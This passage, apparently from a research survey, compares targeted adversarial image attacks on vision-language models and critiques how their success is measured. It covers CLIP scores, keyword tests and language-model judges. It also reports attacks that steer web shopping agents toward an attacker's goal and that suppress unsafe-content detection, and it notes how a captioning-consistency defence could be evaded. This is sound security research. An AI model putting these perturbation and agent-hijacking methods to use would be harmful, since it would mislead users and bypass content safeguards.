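The first three rows come from Nie and colleagues, the fourth from Wang and colleagues, and the last from Zhao and colleagues, who counted success more leniently. All the victim models are from 2026.

M-Attack-V2 is a fairer comparison for O-Attack than M-Attack is, because M-Attack-V2 and O-Attack both average over ten crops. O-Attack still led M-Attack-V2 by 35.5 points on GPT-5.4 and by an average of 13 points across six commercial models. The two attacks differ in late layers, captions, dropout and the variance penalty, so the lead can be attributed only to the combination of these differences.

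PRAF-Attack gives somewhat cleaner evidence that inner layers help. Without its layer-selection module, which probably leaves only last-layer features, it reached 36% on GPT-5.4, close to MPCAttack's 38.3%. Nearly all of its advantage over MPCAttack on that model therefore seems to come from the inner layers. On Claude 4.6, the full attack led by only two points. M-Attack-V2 likewise led MPCAttack on GPT-6 Astra but not on Claude Sonnet 5.5, where both attacks were already near 100%. A ceiling cannot explain PRAF-Attack's small gain on Claude 4.6, which left plenty of room for improvement.

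### Picture targets and the return of captions

FOA-Attack, PRAF-Attack, M-Attack and M-Attack's successor all use pictures as targets, and their losses have no negative term. Text targets would be awkward in these designs because a sentence has no crops to match and no patch in the same position as a patch of the image. A negative picture would be easy to add, since each comparison could subtract the similarity to the original photo.

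O-Attack reintroduces text and a negative example. Its term $\cos(u_\ell, a) - \cos(u_\ell, b)$ has the same form as Wu and colleagues' CLIP attack, with the original photo's caption as the negative text. A language model writes the captions, so the attacker no longer has to choose a contrasting phrase by hand. The ablation removes the whole text term, so it does not separate the effect of the target caption from that of subtracting similarity to the original caption.

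The attack does make the original content much harder for victim models to recognise. Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 whether images contained a given kind of unsafe content, and the attack cut its detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1%. On ordinary questions about photographs, average accuracy over six commercial VLMs fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. Both tests measure the loss of the original content, which an untargeted attack could also cause. To measure targeted success, all four papers compare the victim's description of the attacked image with its description of the target picture.

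## How success is measured

A similarity loss can express at most the gist of a target, and a test that compares two descriptions gives credit for that gist. Cross-entropy aims at one exact wording, and most researchers who used it tested for that wording. Each loss therefore tends to be evaluated with a test that favors it, and a 90% success rate for one loss may reflect a looser standard than a 50% rate for another.

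### Six tests on one reply

The strictest common test is exact match, which requires the reply to be the target text and nothing else. Some researchers require only that the reply contain the target. Target likelihood is the probability that the victim model gives to the target text. A service that returns only text does not reveal this probability. If the attack minimised cross-entropy on the victim itself, a high likelihood shows little more than that the optimiser worked.

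The CLIP score, which Zhao, Pang and colleagues used, is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the reply and the target text. The keyword matching rate is the share of attempts in which the reply contains enough words from a short list for that target, or words with similar meanings. Testers can also have a language model rate the similarity of two descriptions from 0 to 1, then count ratings that reach a chosen threshold as successes.

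When the victim is part of an agent, a tester can check what the agent did and ignore the wording. Wu and colleagues wrote scripts that inspect the final state of a website and the agent's answer, for example to see whether a certain product is in the shopping cart.

Suppose a seller perturbs a product photo with the target "A red vase beside a blue lamp", so that a shopping agent whose user wants a red vase will put the product in the cart. The model that describes the photo writes "A blue vase beside a red lamp" instead. With invented but plausible numbers, the tests give:

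| Test | Result for this reply |
| --- | --- |
| Exact match | Fails, because the colours are the wrong way round |
| Target likelihood | 0.31, although the model wrote something else |
| CLIP score | Perhaps 0.9, where an unrelated reply might score 0.4 |
| Keywords "vase", "lamp" and "red" | Three out of three |
| Language model's rating | Perhaps 0.7, which passes a threshold of 0.3 but not one of 0.8 |
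| Agent's goal | Fails, because the user did not ask for a blue vase |

The likelihood is for a target of seven tokens. The model gives "A" a probability of 0.9 and each of the last five tokens 0.95, but it gives "red" only 0.45 and "blue" 0.5. Greedy decoding picks "blue", so the description first differs from the target at its second word.

The shorter reply "A red vase" matches only two of the three keywords and would probably get a lower CLIP score, but it would give the agent good reason to choose the product, which is what matters to the seller. Reaching the agent's goal is therefore not just a stricter version of the other tests.

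### When CLIP judges a CLIP attack

When an attacker uses PGD to raise an image's similarity to a text on CLIP, reporting that same similarity as the result shows only that the optimization worked, since images with very high similarity on the surrogate model have often failed to transfer to other models.

Scoring the victim's reply is much better, because the victim has to write something relevant. But a CLIP text encoder can miss the same errors as the loss. Let $t$ be the embedding of the target text and $t'$ that of a text with a different meaning, both of length one. For any other vector $w$ of length one,

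$$|w \cdot t - w \cdot t'| \le \|t - t'\|.$$

This limits how well the loss can distinguish the two texts when $w$ is the embedding of the attacked image, and how well the CLIP score can when $w$ is the embedding of the reply. The right-hand side is small when the two texts differ only by a negation, so an attack aimed at "a street with no cars" could produce a reply about traffic and still get a high CLIP score. The loss and the score share exactly the same limit only when they use the same encoder, but other versions of CLIP probably have a similar weakness.

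A language model that reads both texts can detect a missing "no" or a swapped colour, but whether it lowers the rating depends on its instructions. Li and colleagues instructed their judge to check for the same main subject, ignore fine-grained details, and keep the rating high if one description merely adds information. A reply that mentions the target's subject alongside the original one could therefore still pass. It could also pass a keyword test, which checks only for the target's words.

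A judge may be independent of the surrogate but not of the victim. Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2 with GPT-6.1 Sol as both a victim and the judge. The reference text in these tests was the victim's own description of the target picture, so if the victim overlooked an object in the picture, the attack was not penalized for failing to convey it.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, checked such a judge against people by having three annotators assess 300 replies without seeing the judge's decisions. The replies came from their own attack, VISTA, which covers parts of the original photo, records how a VLM's answers change, and concentrates the perturbation on the regions that matter most. Its loss is still similarity to a target picture, computed on eight encoders. The annotators' majority verdict agreed with the judge on 93.7% of replies. The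 success rate was 77.7% by the annotators' count and 79.3% by the judge's.

Raw agreement looks better than it is when nearly every attempt succeeds. On GPT-5, the annotators found a success rate of 92% and the judge 93%. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with those rates would agree 86% of the time (0.92 × 0.93 + 0.08 × 0.07), and the actual agreement was 95%. Cohen's kappa expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

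$$\kappa = \frac{0.95 - 0.86}{1 - 0.86} \approx 0.64.$$

Over all 300 replies, kappa was 0.81, so the judge seems to be a reasonable test of whether a reply has moved to the target's subject. The replies all came from one attack, so the check doesn't show whether people would rank different attacks the same way the judge does.

### Where the threshold lies

Li and colleagues count a success when the judge's rating exceeds 0.3. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy require at least 0.3. In Li and colleagues' instructions, ratings from 0.3 to 0.5 mean "related but not highly similar", so the usual threshold admits replies that the judge itself considers a loose match. Both papers also report stricter thresholds:

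| Threshold | M-Attack on GPT-4o | AnyAttack on GPT-4o | VISTA on GPT-5 | VISTA on Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 41.9% | 97% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 8.2% | 69% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 1.8% | 45% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 23.4% | 0.6% | 28% | 7% |

The GPT-4o columns come from 1,000 images and the VISTA columns from 100. VISTA has two versions, and the one shown here queries the victim itself to find the sensitive regions.

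When the threshold on GPT-4o is raised from 0.3 to 0.5, M-Attack loses less than a third of its successes, while AnyAttack loses four fifths. M-Attack succeeds about twice as often as AnyAttack at the lower threshold and more than seven times as often at the higher one. The wording of the request to the victim has little effect by comparison. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried four ways of asking for a description, and the success rate on each victim varied by at most three points.

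Even the difference between "exceeds" and "at least" in the definition of the threshold could change the success rate. Li and colleagues' rates are the same at a threshold of 0.4 as at 0.5, and the same at 0.6 as at 0.7, so their judge evidently favoured certain scores. About a quarter of M-Attack's images on GPT-4o passed at 0.3 but not at 0.4. If the judge gave those images exactly 0.3, they would pass under "at least" but fail under "exceeds".

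Keyword tests also use thresholds for how many keywords a reply must match. Li and colleagues wrote several keywords for each target picture by hand, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and reported how often a reply matched at least one, more than half, or all of them. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used three keywords per target and reported how often a reply matched at least one, at least two, or all three. These thresholds are equivalent for three keywords, but with four, a reply that matches two meets "at least two" and not "more than half".

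On Li and colleagues' main set of 100 images, M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o could be any of four numbers:

| Test | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Judge's rating above 0.3 | 95% |
| At least one keyword | 82% |
| More than half of the keywords | 54% |
| All keywords | 13% |

Of these tests, the judge gives M-Attack the highest success rate, but a keyword test can give a weak attack a higher rate than the judge does. Zhao and colleagues ran the older method of matching whole images to a target picture with one encoder at a time. On GPT-6 Astra, 13% to 14% of the replies contained at least one keyword, while the judge accepted at most 2%. A word such as "person" or "water" can fit both the original photo and the target, so the attack probably didn't cause some of the matches. Scoring clean images the same way would show how many, but the main comparison doesn't include this control.

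The two kinds of test can also rank attacks differently. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, VISTA's success rate was 85% under the judge, compared with 81% for M-Attack. When success required two keywords, VISTA's rate was 29% and M-Attack's was 55%. The replies to VISTA's images apparently matched the target's general subject but left out more of its details. With 100 images, the 95% confidence interval around M-Attack's 81% runs from 72% to 88%, so VISTA's lead under the judge could easily be due to chance. The 26-point gap on keywords is much less likely to be due to chance.

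### From caption to action

An attacker may get the intended words into a caption without making the agent take the intended action. Wu and colleagues measured both steps on 200 tasks in VisualWebArena, a test environment with a classifieds site, a shop and a forum. Each task pairs a user's request with an attacker's conflicting goal. The researchers chose requests that an agent could complete without interference, and started each run on the page with the attacked image so the agent could not miss it. Success rates would presumably be lower in ordinary browsing.

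| Attack on an agent using GPT-4o | Captions with the attacker's content | Tasks that reached the attacker's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy on an open captioner | 92% | 31% |
| CLIP attack, with GPT-4o writing the captions | 38% | 19% |
| CLIP attack, without captions | – | 10% |
| Text typed into the listing, with no change to the image | – | 40% |

The last row roughly shows how much a perfect caption could achieve. Typed text reaches GPT-4o word for word, yet the agent carried out the attacker's goal in only 40% of tasks. Most of the drop from 92% to 31% therefore probably happens after the perturbation has changed the caption. When GPT-4V chose the actions instead of GPT-4o, the attack on the captioner succeeded in 67% of tasks. Both models relied on the same open captioner, so the loss function can't explain the difference.

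The attacker's success rate also depends on other parts of the agent. Wu and colleagues added an evaluator, a model that reviews the agent's attempt and can prompt another one. The rate fell from 31% to 25% when the evaluator received a clean caption, but rose to 36% when it received the attacked one. In another test, GPT-4o also captioned each image, and its caption replaced the captioner's whenever the two conflicted. This cut the rate to almost zero, though an attacker who knew about the check could use the CLIP attack on GPT-4o's captions instead.

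About a third of the cross-entropy attack's successful captions led to the attacker's goal, compared with half of the CLIP attack's. This could be because many of the captioner's target texts were commands, which Wu and colleagues suspect GPT-4o has learned to resist when they come from untrusted sources. A caption with a false colour would be less likely to trigger that resistance. Selection could also explain the difference, if the targets that transferred successfully to GPT-4o belonged to the easier tasks.

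Without captions, the agent sees the attacked image only as part of a screenshot, where it fills less than 5% of the pixels. In Wu and colleagues' synthetic test of image size and surrounding text, success ranged from 13% to 55%. Guessing among the test's four images would succeed 25% of the time, so the 29% for a 128-pixel image in a 2048-pixel screenshot without text is barely evidence of an effect. Adding text that described the original image lowered the rate to 13%. This is below chance, which suggests that the text steered the model away from the attacked image.

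The number of pixels in the image may matter as well as its share of the screenshot. If the screenshots were square, a 128-pixel image covers about 6% of a 512-pixel screenshot, and a 256-pixel image covers under 2% of a 2048-pixel one. With descriptive text present, the larger image did better despite its smaller share, at 33% against 22%. Without text, the smaller image did better, at 45% against 40%.

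### Why the agent results do not rank the losses

The 31% for cross-entropy and the 19% for the CLIP attack are not directly comparable. The cross-entropy attack used the weights of the captioner it targeted, while the CLIP attack had to transfer to GPT-4o, whose weights are closed. These experiments did not test cross-entropy on that kind of transfer.

The captioner's target texts included commands and false claims about things that can't be seen, while the example targets for the CLIP attack were visual. The overall success rates don't show how each attack did on each kind of target.

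The choice of test could have decided which attack scored higher, even if both had aimed at the same open captioner with a target such as "a red chair". Exact match would favour cross-entropy, because it would count "a chair that is red" as a failure. A test of whether an agent looking for a red chair selects the listing would treat the two captions alike.
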